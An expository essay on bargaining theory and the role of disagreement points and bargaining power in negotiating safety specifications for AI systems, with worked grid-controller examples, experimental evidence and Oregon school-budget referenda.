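# Disagreement points and bargaining power in negotiating AI specifications

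## Why a negotiated AI specification needs a fallback

A safety specification for an AI system formally states what the system must and must not do, precisely enough that a person or a program can check the system's behaviour against it. The stakeholders are the people, groups and bodies whose preferences count in setting the specification, and they will often want different ones. Some researchers propose to treat the choice as a bargaining problem, in which each stakeholder puts a value on the possible specifications and a formula from economics picks a compromise. The formula also requires the payoffs the stakeholders would get if they did not agree. These payoffs are the fallback point, which economists call the disagreement point. Two designers who use the same formula for the same stakeholders but choose different fallback points can end up with different rules for the AI.

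### Proofs need a specification from somewhere

Bargaining arises in AI safety through a design called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world. A safety specification, also mathematical, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate proving that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

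Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, describes how the parts would work together. People and AI models jointly write the world model for some application, such as balancing an electricity grid, and human teams audit it. They also write the specification, which might put a ceiling on the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have stayed unharmed had the AI done nothing. AI models search for a proof that a trained controller respects the ceiling, and a much simpler program checks the proof. If verification fails, a more cautious backup controller takes over. (That backup is a piece of engineering and has nothing to do with the fallback point in bargaining.)

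Verification shows only that a controller meets a given specification. Suppose that in a power shortage one specification cuts off factories before hospitals, and another does the reverse. A verifier can certify controllers against either with equal rigour, but the proof doesn't show which specification the grid should have. In *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) use the engineering terms verification, which means checking whether the system was built right, and validation, which means checking whether the right system was built. They think people can't eliminate disagreement over how AI should behave, but can manage it by accepted means, as they do by voting. They recommend work that combines social choice theory (the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision) with methods for optimising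 several objectives at once. Dalrymple recognised a danger in his own approach, which is that a method for making AI provably obey arbitrary specifications works just as well on a specification that some of the affected people had no part in writing.

### What ARIA asked for and what it has funded

The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research in the UK, and has a budget of £59 million. It addressed the danger through a strand of work called TA1.4, "sociotechnical integration". The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams over up to 18 months and listed five example problems. One, headed "quantitative bargaining solutions", was to find the mechanisms that "could best navigate irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences".

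ARIA suggested two approaches. Researchers could take the stakeholders' "reach-avoid" specifications (get to these states, stay out of those) and combine them into a single score for any course of events the system could bring about. Or they could use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to map the best available trade-offs between the stakeholders, and then find a policy that carries out the bargaining solution. The task description does not mention a fallback point, although the usual bargaining solutions require one and Dalrymple has proposed using what each party could expect if a randomly chosen party decided alone.

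The page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists six funded projects. Five are on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, verification that preserves privacy, and deliberation about specifications. The sixth, "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach", is the closest to the bargaining question and is led by the computer scientist Markus Brill.

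In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning because Dalrymple now expected mainstream models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, still asks for quantitative bargaining solutions, and extends the request to cases where stakeholders' preferences and attitudes to risk are only partly known.

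Brill's project has produced a method for aggregating safety preferences, but not a bargaining formula. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to when each voter reports how much she values every option and which ones she finds acceptable. They rule an option out if too few voters accept it, if it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or if a decisively better option is available. The rule they favour for the first two requirements admits only options that at least half the voters accept. It also lets a united group of *s* voters out of *n* block a fraction *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options, so 20 voters in 100 can block a quarter of them whatever the other 80 report.

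Dong and colleagues tested this on 319 cases in which annotators had judged four AI answers to an ethical prompt. In 50 cases, a simple majority threshold let through an answer that a minority could have blocked if it had veto power in proportion to its size. In 52 cases, a proportional veto with no majority requirement let through an answer that fewer than half the annotators accepted. The rule that combines the threshold and the veto let through neither kind of answer. It has no Nash product (the formula below) or fallback point. But the set of acceptable options can be empty, and then either the old system keeps running or there is no system, so somebody has to have a view about which it will be.

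Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, also with ARIA funding, come closer to naming the fallback. Their stakeholders each have a minimum bar and answer only "accept" or "reject" to a proposed deployment. They observe that people commonly set the bar by a reference point, such as the system now in use or a conservative baseline, so accepting a proposal means judging it at least as good as what would otherwise be deployed. The proposals can be lotteries, such as sending 90% of traffic to a capable but riskier model and 10% to a more robust one. In one example, three stakeholders have bars of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, and each of the three options fails at least one bar. Mixing the options in proportions of 25%, 60% and 15% gives the stakeholders 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, which clears all three bars.

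The bars here serve much the same purpose as a fallback point. But the aim is to find any mixture that everyone accepts, or to prove that none exists. When many mixtures clear every bar, stakeholders will prefer different ones, and a bargaining formula is needed to choose among them.

### The bargaining model

The electricity grid from the earlier example has two stakeholders, a group of hospitals and a group of factories. The hospitals want the AI to hold large reserves of power at all times, while the factories prefer cheap power with occasional outages. Each possible specification gives each side a utility, a number for how much that side likes the expected result. Each specification is therefore a point on a chart with the hospitals' utility on the horizontal axis and the factories' utility on the vertical axis. The feasible set is the region these points fill if we allow lotteries between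 specifications. Its upper-right edge is the Pareto frontier, where neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

The fallback is also a point on the chart, usually inside the region. Any point above and to the right of it is better for both sides than having no agreement. Moving from the fallback to such a point is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off than a stated baseline. The hospitals' gain from a specification is how far it lies to the right of the fallback, and the factories' gain is how far it lies above.

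*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses the standard definition of a bargaining problem as a pair (*S*, *d*), where *S* is the feasible set and *d* lists the utility each party receives without agreement. At least one point in *S* must be at least as good as *d* for every party, or there is nothing to bargain about. Theorists usually also assume that *S* is closed and convex, so that the formula picks exactly one point. A convex set has no holes or dents, and the lotteries ensure that *S* is convex.

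The best-known formula is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback point:

$$\max_{u \in S,\ u \ge d} \ (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)\cdots(u_n - d_n)$$

Suppose that the two utilities add up to 10 everywhere on the grid's Pareto frontier, and that without agreement the hospitals would have 2 and the factories 4. An agreement on the frontier then adds 4 points in total. A specification worth 4 to the hospitals and 6 to the factories gives each side a gain of 2, so the product of the gains is 4. A specification worth 5 to each side gives gains of 3 and 1, so the product is 3. The formula picks the specification that splits the gains evenly, even though it leaves the two sides with unequal utilities.

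The formula needs a fallback because utilities, like everyday temperatures, have no natural zero. A party's preferences among lotteries determine its utility scale except for the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary. In the grid example, the product of the raw utilities is largest at 5 for each side. If the hospitals add 4 to every number they report, their preferences stay the same, but the largest product moves to a specification worth 3 to them and 7 to the factories on the old scale, so they lose 2 points. Measuring gains from the fallback gives the product a meaningful zero, because the extra 4 appears in both the utility and the fallback and cancels.

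This insensitivity to the choice of scale is one of the axioms from which Nash derived his formula. The others require that no party could do better without another doing worse, that reordering the parties changes nothing, and that removing some of the rejected outcomes doesn't change the choice. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) sets out these axioms and the main alternative to Nash's formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which drops the last axiom and gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Most other formulas also use a fallback.

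The Nash solution can also be read as a forecast. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) cites the finding that rational parties who take turns making offers converge on the same outcome. So one can defend the formula as a fair arbitrator's rule or as a prediction of where hard bargaining would end, but the same fallback number may not suit both uses.

If wage talks fail, the fallback is either a strike or the workers finding other jobs, and nobody has to specify it in advance. But someone has to write the fallback into a formula for negotiating AI specifications.

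### Three things people call bargaining power

When people say that one side has more bargaining power, they may mean that it has a better fallback. If the factories own generators and would lose little from a collapse of the talks, their entry in *d* is high, and the formula measures their gains from that starting point. This affects the outcome even if nobody behaves badly or is aware of it.

They may mean instead that one side has a larger bargaining weight. A designer can raise each party's gain to a power before multiplying, and a party with a larger exponent takes more of the gains whatever the fallback is. In the grid example, exponents of 3/4 for the hospitals and 1/4 for the factories give the hospitals 3 of the 4 points on offer, so both sides end at 5. But a larger weight cannot push the other party below its fallback. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*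 (2026) shows this in a model where humans and an AI divide the proceeds of a partnership. As the AI's weight approaches 1, its share approaches the largest one that still leaves the humans with their fallback. Similarly, a larger weight for the hospitals could push the factories down towards their fallback of 4, but not below it.

Weights are at least visible, and people can argue about them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that different groups' preferences may deserve different weights at different stages of building an AI system, and that the weights should themselves be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advice. This seems right, but equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment. Even if a designer gives every stakeholder an exponent of 1, inequality in the fallback *d* still carries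 over into the outcome.

Finally, bargaining power can mean the ability to change the fallback by making threats. A threat is an action that a party commits to taking if talks fail, chosen for its effect on the bargain. The factories might commit to leaving the shared grid if there is no agreement, knowing that this would make power more expensive for everyone who stayed. Even if leaving would hurt the factories, committing to it can benefit them, provided that leaving would hurt the hospitals sufficiently more and that the hospitals believe the threat. The scope for such threats depends on how the numbers in *d* are set. If they reflect what would really happen after a breakdown, each party has some reason to make a breakdown worse for the others. If the designer fixes them in advance, on grounds that no party can influence, such threats cannot change them.

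## How the fallback changes the agreement

Once a designer has chosen a formula, anyone can calculate how much a better fallback is worth. The calculation is simplest when the parties divide a fixed total, such as a sum of money they all value at its face amount.

### Dividing a fixed total

Call the total *T* and suppose that *n* parties share it. Each party first receives its fallback, and the parties then split equally whatever remains:

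$$x_i = d_i + \frac{T - (d_1 + d_2 + \cdots + d_n)}{n}$$

This is the Nash bargaining solution for a fixed total, because a product of gains with a fixed sum is largest when the gains are equal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same division, because it gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is the whole remainder for every party.

With two parties, the formula becomes

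$$x_1 = \frac{T + d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

If the total is 100 and the fallbacks are 30 and 10, the parties get 60 and 40. If the first party's fallback rises to 40, they get 65 and 35. Each extra unit of fallback raises that party's share by only half a unit, because it takes one unit from the remainder that the two parties split equally. The other party's share falls by half a unit.

With ten parties, improving one party's fallback by one unit gives that party 0.9 units more and each of the others 0.1 less. A better fallback therefore helps a party more in a large negotiation than in a small one, and negotiations over an AI system that affects many groups would be large.

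With bargaining weights as exponents, the Nash solution becomes

$$\max_{u \in S,\ u \ge d} \ (u_1 - d_1)^{w_1}(u_2 - d_2)^{w_2}\cdots(u_n - d_n)^{w_n}$$

If the weights add up to 1 and the parties divide a fixed total, party *i* gets its fallback plus a fraction *w<sub>i</sub>* of what remains after all the fallbacks are subtracted. Raising its own fallback by one unit therefore raises its share by 1 − *w<sub>i</sub>*, so a better fallback helps a party more when its weight is small. The gain is three quarters of a unit at a weight of 1/4 but only a quarter of a unit at a weight of 3/4.

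### Four fallbacks for one grid controller

Parties negotiating an AI specification are rarely dividing a fixed total, since some rules hurt one side only a little and help the other a lot. Suppose a grid operator and a town's residents bargain over the specification of an AI grid controller. The operator wants freedom to cut costs, and the residents want strict limits on power cuts. If we write the operator's utility first, the residents' favourite specification gives (0, 100) and the operator's gives (100, 0). A third specification, which forbids long power cuts to homes but otherwise leaves the operator free, gives (80, 60).

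The Pareto frontier runs in straight lines between these three points:

$$u_2 = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}u_1 \ \text{ up to } u_1 = 80, \qquad u_2 = 300 - 3u_1 \ \text{ from there to } u_1 = 100$$

On the shallow line, the operator gains 2 points for every point the residents give up, but on the steep line it gains only a third of a point.

Finding the Nash solution does not require calculus. Along either line, extended if necessary, the product of the gains over the fallback is largest halfway between the point where the operator gains nothing and the point where the residents gain nothing. If that halfway point lies on the actual frontier, it is the solution. If neither line has its halfway point on the frontier, the solution is the corner at (80, 60).

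Suppose that without an agreement, a loosely regulated controller stays in use, which is worth 70 to the operator and 10 to the residents. On the steep line, the operator gains nothing at (70, 90), and the residents gain nothing at (96.7, 10). The midpoint, (83.3, 50), is on the frontier. There the operator gains 13.3 and the residents gain 40. The product of these gains is 533, compared with 500 at the corner.

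If the town imposes a moratorium on AI control until there is an agreement, the fallback might be (0, 50). On the shallow line, the two points are then (0, 100) and (100, 50), so the solution is their midpoint, (50, 75).

**A random dictator.** If a coin toss decides who chooses the specification, each side has an even chance of getting its favourite. The fallback is then (50, 50), the midpoint of the two favourites, as in Soileau (2008), *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*. The points on the shallow line where one side gets only its fallback are (50, 75) and (100, 50), and the solution is their midpoint, (75, 62.5).

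In the worst case, the fallback is (0, 0), because each side values its worst outcome at 0. The halfway point of the shallow line, (100, 50), is past the corner, and that of the steep line, (50, 150), is before it, so the solution is the corner itself.

| Fallback | Utilities without agreement | Nash solution | Gains over the fallback | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | (70, 10) | (83.3, 50) | 13.3 and 40 | (85.8, 42.6) |
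| Moratorium | (0, 50) | (50, 75) | 50 and 25 | (45.5, 77.3) |
| Random dictator | (50, 50) | (75, 62.5) | 25 and 12.5 | (70, 65) |
| Worst case | (0, 0) | (80, 60) | 80 and 60 | (66.7, 66.7) |

The operator's utility is 83.3 if the existing system is the fallback and 50 if a moratorium is, although the available specifications and both sides' preferences are the same. Switching the formula from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky matters less here, changing the operator's utility by 13.3 points in the worst-case row and by 5 or less in the others.

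In this example, changing the weights has a smaller effect than changing the fallback. With the random-dictator fallback, giving the residents twice the operator's weight moves the residents from 62.5 to 66.7 points and the operator from 75 to 66.7. The residents still get far less than the 75 points they get with equal weights and a moratorium as the fallback.

### A better fallback never hurts

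*Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (Thomson, 1987) shows that under the best-known bargaining solutions, a party whose fallback improves never ends up worse off. The result assumes that the feasible set and everyone else's fallback stay the same.

Raising the operator's fallback can't move the Nash solution to an agreement that is worse for the operator. When the fallback rises, the operator's gain from every possible agreement falls by the same amount, which is a larger fraction of the gain for agreements it liked less. An agreement that was worse for the operator than the old solution already had a smaller product of gains, and that product now shrinks by a larger fraction, so it stays smaller. This holds for any number of parties and any weights.

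The conditions matter in practice because events that improve one party's fallback often change something else. A court ruling that allows the existing grid controller to stay in use might raise the operator's fallback and lower the residents', and both changes would help the operator. But if the operator improves its fallback by buying a rival controller, the purchase may use up money that would have paid for a better joint system. The feasible set then shrinks, and the operator can end up worse off.

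The result also leaves open whether a better fallback helps at all. Starting from (0, 0), the operator's fallback can rise to 60 while the agreement stays at (80, 60). If it rises to 70, the agreement moves to (85, 45). The residents' fallback can likewise rise from 0 to 20 without any effect. Along a straight stretch of the frontier, however, each extra point of a party's own fallback adds half a point to what that party gets, just as with a fixed total. A designer's error in estimating the fallback may therefore be harmless near a corner but change the specification elsewhere.

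Some theorists have looked for formulas that always respond to a change in the fallback. According to *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011), the weighted egalitarian solutions are the only formulas that make each party's payoff strictly fall whenever another's fallback rises and also meet some further axioms. These solutions divide the gains in fixed proportions, such as one point for the operator to each point for the residents. Someone must therefore decide how many of the operator's points equal one of the residents', a comparison the Nash solution doesn't need.

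Thomson also tested a stronger requirement, that the party whose fallback improves should be the only one to gain. This holds automatically for two parties on the frontier, but the best-known solutions don't generally satisfy it when there are more. Suppose the town's shops want the same specifications as the operator, both get a utility of *x*, and the residents get 10 − *x*. With all fallbacks at 0, the Nash solution sets *x* at 6.7. If the operator's fallback rises to 2, *x* rises to 7.1, and the shops gain as much as the operator although their own fallback hasn't changed.

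### When the fallback is uncertain

The parties may not know what will happen if talks fail. Suppose a regulator will soon either let the existing grid controller continue, at (70, 10), or impose a moratorium, at (0, 50), with equal probability. The operator and the residents could settle now, using the average, (35, 30), as the fallback, or wait for the decision and bargain afterwards.

Chun and Thomson (1990) studied such cases in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*. One requirement in this literature, disagreement point concavity, is that every party should expect to do at least as well by settling now, on the basis of expected payoffs, as by waiting (Bossert and Peters, 1999, *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*).

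The Nash solution fails this test in the grid example. Settling now leads to (80, 60). Waiting leads to (83.3, 50) or (50, 75), which average (66.7, 62.5). The operator wants to settle and the residents want to wait, even though the specification at (70, 65) would be better for both than the average result of waiting. The egalitarian solution, which gives both sides equal gains, passes. It leads to (70, 65) now, compared with an average of (61.7, 56.7) after waiting. It passes whenever the feasible set is convex, because the equal gain available from the average fallback is then at least the average of the equal gains available from the separate fallbacks.

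The Nash solution does meet some weaker requirements. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) uses axioms about uncertain fallbacks to single out a family of formulas that includes the Nash and egalitarian solutions. Under the Nash solution, moving the fallback part of the way towards the agreed outcome leaves the agreement unchanged. This useful property is the main axiom in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*. Suppose the random dictator is the fallback for the grid, but the parties learn that if talks fail there is a 50% chance that the regulator will impose (75, 62.5) anyway. Their fallback improves to (62.5, 56.25), and they still agree on (75, 62.5).

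The parties cannot average over the possible fallbacks if nobody can assign them probabilities. Bossert and Peters consider pessimistic parties, who judge a formula by the smaller of their gains under two possible fallbacks. The Nash solution gives the operator a gain of 13.3 under the existing system and 50 under the moratorium, and gives the residents 40 and 25, so their smaller gains are 13.3 and 25. The parties could raise these to 15 and 30 by planning to agree on (85, 45) if the existing system continues and (40, 80) if there is a moratorium. Bossert and Peters prove that a formula avoids this kind of waste only if, for a given feasible set, it starts at the fallback and follows a fixed path on which no party's gain falls as another's rises. The egalitarian solution is an example.

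The problem is harder when each party knows its own fallback but not the other's. If a formula gives a party half a point more for each extra point of fallback, a party that can report its own fallback has an incentive to exaggerate it. Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, ask whether a procedure could be designed to remove this incentive. They assume that the parties know each other's utilities for every possible agreement, that they know some agreement beats disagreement, that the frontier is straight, and that every combination of the possible fallbacks could occur. They prove that if the procedure always reaches an efficient agreement and gives both parties a reason to report honestly, a party's expected payoff can't depend on its fallback.

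In their example, two people must decide which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. If both would rather toss a coin for the dollar than take the 25 cents, any procedure that is efficient and treats them alike must toss a fair coin, even if one of them fears failure far more than the other. A procedure could respond to the fallbacks if it sometimes let the talks fail, since the risk of failure can deter people from exaggerating. But then both sides would have a reason to renegotiate after each failure.

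If the parties' fallbacks are statistically independent, the result holds for any shape of frontier and any number of parties. If they are correlated, it can fail when there are three or more parties, or when the frontier has a kink (as in the grid example) and each side has at least three possible fallbacks. These exceptions look too delicate for a designer to rely on. A designer who wants the formula for an AI specification to respond to fallbacks will probably need evidence for them beyond what the stakeholders report.

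### How strongly people respond

Laboratory bargainers respond to their fallbacks much less than the formulas predict. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013), Anbarci and Feltovich had people divide a sum of money with changing partners. In each round, a computer randomly drew unequal fallbacks, between 5% and 45% of the sum, and showed them to both players. In one version, the Nash demand game, the players each made a single demand at the same time and received their fallbacks if the demands together exceeded the sum. In the other, they could exchange offers freely until time ran out.

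Theory predicts that each extra pound of a player's own fallback adds 50 pence to what she gets, and that each extra pound of her partner's takes away 50 pence. Both effects were around 20 pence in the demand game and around 30 in free bargaining. Overall, people responded about half as much as predicted. The shortfall appeared in both early and late rounds, and persisted when the stakes changed moderately.

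Anbarci and Feltovich considered three explanations for why people responded less to the fallbacks than predicted. Risk aversion doesn't explain it, because in standard models it either leaves the combined response to the two fallbacks at the predicted level or raises it. A model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, had mixed success at best. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs as well as their own could account for the main results.

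*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports a follow-up experiment with 176 participants that casts doubt on whether concern for others is the full explanation. Participants earned their fallbacks by turning letters into numbers for five minutes, at 15 pence a word, and then bargained in pairs over £10. Some had easier words than others, so in about a quarter of the pairs one person's fallback was more than £5, and that person would lose money by agreeing to an equal split.

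The table gives the combined response to both fallbacks among pairs that reached an agreement, as a share of the response that theory predicts.

| | Single simultaneous demands | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above half the money | 25% | 68% |
| One fallback above half the money | 72% | 87% |

Only the 87% figure is statistically compatible with a full response. When neither fallback was above £5, 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% in free bargaining were equal splits. When one was above £5, the figures fell to 5% and 8%. The equal split seems to be an obvious outcome for two people to agree on, especially when they have only one chance to make compatible demands. The researchers doubt that dislike of inequality alone can explain the results, since there is no clear reason for it to be stronger in one game than in the other.

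Earlier experiments reviewed by Anbarci and Feltovich also mostly found a partial response. Fischer, Güth and Pull (2007) found a response about three quarters as large as predicted. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the fallback and other sources of bargaining power, and found responses between 48% and 88% of the predicted size.

People's willingness to split equally also depends on how much doing so reduces the total. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, let 112 people negotiate freely over short lists of contracts, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. Almost everyone chose the equal contract when it also gave the largest total. When an unequal contract gave a larger total, more than half the pairs chose an unequal one in some cases. More pairs chose the equal contract when there were two unequal alternatives than when there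 was one, apparently because it then looked like a compromise. This conflicts with Nash's axiom that removing rejected options shouldn't change the choice, so people's agreements can differ from the Nash solution even when the fallback is zero for both.

### Should a formula apply the full effect?

Suppose two stakeholders divide 100 points and have fallbacks of 45 and 5. The Nash solution gives them 70 and 30. If they responded as participants did in the 2013 experiment, they would end up nearer 62 and 38 in free bargaining, or 58 and 42 in the demand game. A designer who uses the formula to predict what stakeholders would have agreed on may therefore give the side with the worse fallback too little. The experiments don't refute a designer who defends the formula as fair, but they suggest that many people don't think a better fallback entitles its owner to the full advantage the formula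 gives.

The experiments don't justify simply halving the effect in a formula, because they involved pairs of individuals and small sums, whereas the stakeholders in an AI system may be companies or governments with professional negotiators. Framing may also matter. Anbarci and Feltovich conjecture that if people received their fallbacks first and then bargained over the remainder, they would mostly split the remainder equally, which would give the fallback its full effect. A designer who shows stakeholders only their gains over the fallback may therefore get different agreements from one who shows them total payoffs.

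Agreement can also become impossible if the split responds less to the fallbacks than the Nash solution does. With fallbacks of 80 and 10, the Nash solution gives 85 and 15. A formula with 60% of that response would give 71 and 29, and the first party would refuse because it could get 80 without an agreement. The split therefore has to respond more strongly when one side's fallback is very good, as it did in the laboratory.

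A formula that imitates people's weaker response to the fallback in the laboratory also needs a reference point to pull the agreement towards. With money, the natural reference point is an equal split. In the grid example, giving each side the same number of points isn't equal in any useful sense until someone decides how the operator's points compare with the residents', a comparison the Nash solution doesn't need.

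## The status quo as the fallback

The most obvious fallback is the status quo, meaning whatever happens without the agreement. Its main attraction is that no party can lose by taking part, because the Nash solution gives every party at least its fallback. Other fallbacks don't guarantee this. With a moratorium as the fallback, the grid operator from the last section gets 50 points, although the existing controller already gives it 70.

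A status quo fallback also gives consent some meaning, since a party that accepts could have refused and kept what it had. It also fits how people bargain, because a party will leave if the formula gives it less than it could get alone.

In a podcast interview with Filan, the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the interview itself as an example. Without an agreement to record it, Critch would have spent the day writing, and Filan might have interviewed somebody else. They went ahead because both preferred the interview. A mediator usually can't tell how good each side's alternative is, so Critch suggests treating its value as a random variable and making every mutual improvement available. Suppose each side's alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other's. A plan worth 60 to each side has a 36% chance of beating both alternatives. If the mediator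 can make it worth 70 to one side at no cost to the other, the chance rises to 42%. Critch sees this as a way to make cooperation more likely, which is a different aim from making it fair.

### Four meanings of "status quo"

People who propose the status quo as the fallback for an AI specification may have any of these in mind:

- **No such system.** Engineers go on running the grid by hand. Dalrymple has proposed a larger version of this baseline, a world without superintelligence.
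- **Today's systems and rules.** These include any AI already in use, so a company can improve its fallback by deploying something before the talks begin.
- **Continued development without new rules.** The fallback is then a forecast of what AI will do in the coming years if nobody agrees on anything.
- **Rival systems.** Each party builds or buys its own.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who might share one AI system. If a couple can't agree on how their household robot should behave, they may end up with two robots that get in each other's way. If two countries can't agree, they may race to build military AI, with less time to make it safe. Critch argues that asking whose values a shared system ought to serve is pointless unless both parties prefer sharing it to acting separately, because otherwise the shared system won't exist.

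The choice among these baselines can matter as much as the choice between the status quo and some other fallback. Suppose two countries can build a joint system worth 120 points. If today's situation gives each of them 50 and serves as the fallback, they get 60 each. But suppose that without an agreement they would race, and that the race is worth 10 to the first country and 40 to the second, which is ahead. With the race as the fallback, they get 45 and 75. Both countries do better than they would in the race, but the first is worse off than it is today.

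The arguments for the status quo therefore support different fallbacks when the technology is changing quickly. The argument that the fallback should be what would really happen favours the race, while the argument that nobody should end up worse off, as most people would understand it, favours the present. Writing "status quo" into the formula can't satisfy both. On either reading, the guarantee covers only stakeholders with an entry in *d*, which leaves out a third country that the joint system harms.

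### A future that nobody observes

The fallback is a race that never happens if the two countries agree, so nobody can test their claims about how it would go. Each country has a reason to exaggerate its prospects, and van Damme and Lang showed that it is hard to design a procedure that removes this incentive.

Honest disagreement about who would win a race can also prevent a deal. Suppose a joint system is worth 100 points in total, while a race is worth 80 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both countries think the first has a 70% chance of winning, their fallbacks are 56 and 24, and they can split the remaining 20. But if each country thinks it has a 70% chance itself, each values its fallback at 56. Those fallbacks add up to 112, so no division of 100 satisfies both, even though the race would destroy a fifth of the value.

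Critch's main theorem applies when parties with different beliefs jointly own a machine and no change to its policy would benefit them all. The machine must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and over time it must give more priority to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. In effect, the parties bet on their beliefs, which can make a shared system more attractive when each is confident of being right. But the machine can only settle bets about what it observes, and it will never observe the race. Critch told Filan that he doesn't recommend designing systems this way because he expects the dynamics to produce many bad outcomes.

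### The party that likes things as they are

If every stakeholder must agree, anyone who is satisfied with the status quo can block a change. Suppose the existing grid controller were worth 95 points to the operator instead of 70, and still 10 to the residents. The operator would then reject any specification that gave the residents more than 15 points, although some would give them up to 100.

The problem grows with the number of stakeholders. If each of 20 stakeholders has an independent 5% chance of preferring the present to every proposed change, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does. The others may be able to buy that stakeholder's consent, but they would then be paying it for being content with the present.

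The veto can also be useful, since it lets a small group keep a safety rule that everyone else wants to drop. But critics object that a status quo fallback protects unjust starting positions as well as just ones.

### Oregon's school budgets

Majority voting removes the individual veto, but the fallback still matters, especially if one party controls what the others vote on. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed a vote on public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget makes a proposal, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed by law, called the reversion.

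Suppose each voter has an ideal budget and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. The median voter's ideal is 100. If the reversion is 0, a majority will accept any budget up to 200, because 200 is no further from 100 than 0 is. If the reversion is 60, the official can get at most 140. If it is 100 or more, no larger budget can pass and the reversion stands. So a higher reversion leads to lower spending, up to the median voter's ideal.

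Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. According to ordinary cost–benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. But if the department controls the proposal, a worse old bridge lets it win approval for a more expensive new one. In their example, if the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a project they all wish were cheaper. Their consent tells us little when the only alternative is terrible, even though a majority did prefer the project to the old bridge.

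Oregon's school districts provided a test because they set their budgets in this way and had very different reversions. The law calculated each district's reversion from a base that was tied to its 1916 spending and grew 6% a year. Some districts had a large base and others had none, for reasons that had little to do with what their schools needed in the 1970s.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on school budgets for 1971–72. The average first proposal was $957 per student. They estimated that schools could not stay open on a reversion below about $211 per student. Districts with reversions just below this threshold proposed 14.3% more than districts just above it, which suggests that officials exploited the prospect of closure. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 25%.

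Above the threshold, proposals rose by about 1.8% for each 10% increase in the reversion, whereas the simple model predicts that they should fall. This doesn't refute the general theory, because Romer and Rosenthal had shown that the effect can go either way when officials don't know who will vote. But the evidence for a threat of closure is stronger than the evidence that every improvement in the fallback restrains the official.

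Voters also seem to have misjudged the fallback, and people's beliefs about the fallback are what influence their votes. They behaved almost as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, didn't exist. Had they counted it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold, and the prospect of closure would have lost most of its influence.

Closure was nevertheless a real prospect, since some Oregon districts that failed to pass a budget had closed their schools for several months. In the 1971 votes, 69 districts passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. In the 42 districts where the first proposal failed, officials rarely cut it by much. Nineteen kept the same proposal or raised it slightly, and only 10 cut it by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that some voters may have changed their minds as closure came nearer.

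From 1987 to 1990, Oregon had a "safety net" that set the reversion at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply reduced officials' ability to use the reversion as a threat. This is probably the most useful evidence, because the reversion changed while the districts stayed the same.

District size may also matter. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a study of Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986, found that large districts used low reversions to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that among 544 New York districts, large ones behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted.

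An official with sole control of the proposal gains more from a bad fallback than a party to a Nash bargain does. In the earlier example of 100 points and fallbacks of 30 and 10, the Nash solution gives the parties 60 and 40, but if the first party can make a single final offer, it can take almost 90. If both fallbacks fall by 10, the Nash solution doesn't change, but the party making the offer can take almost all 100. A company that drafts an AI specification and presents it to a hospital as a final offer similarly benefits if the hospital has no good alternative. A bargaining formula removes the final offer, but whoever decides which specifications to feed into the formula may still have some of the official's power.
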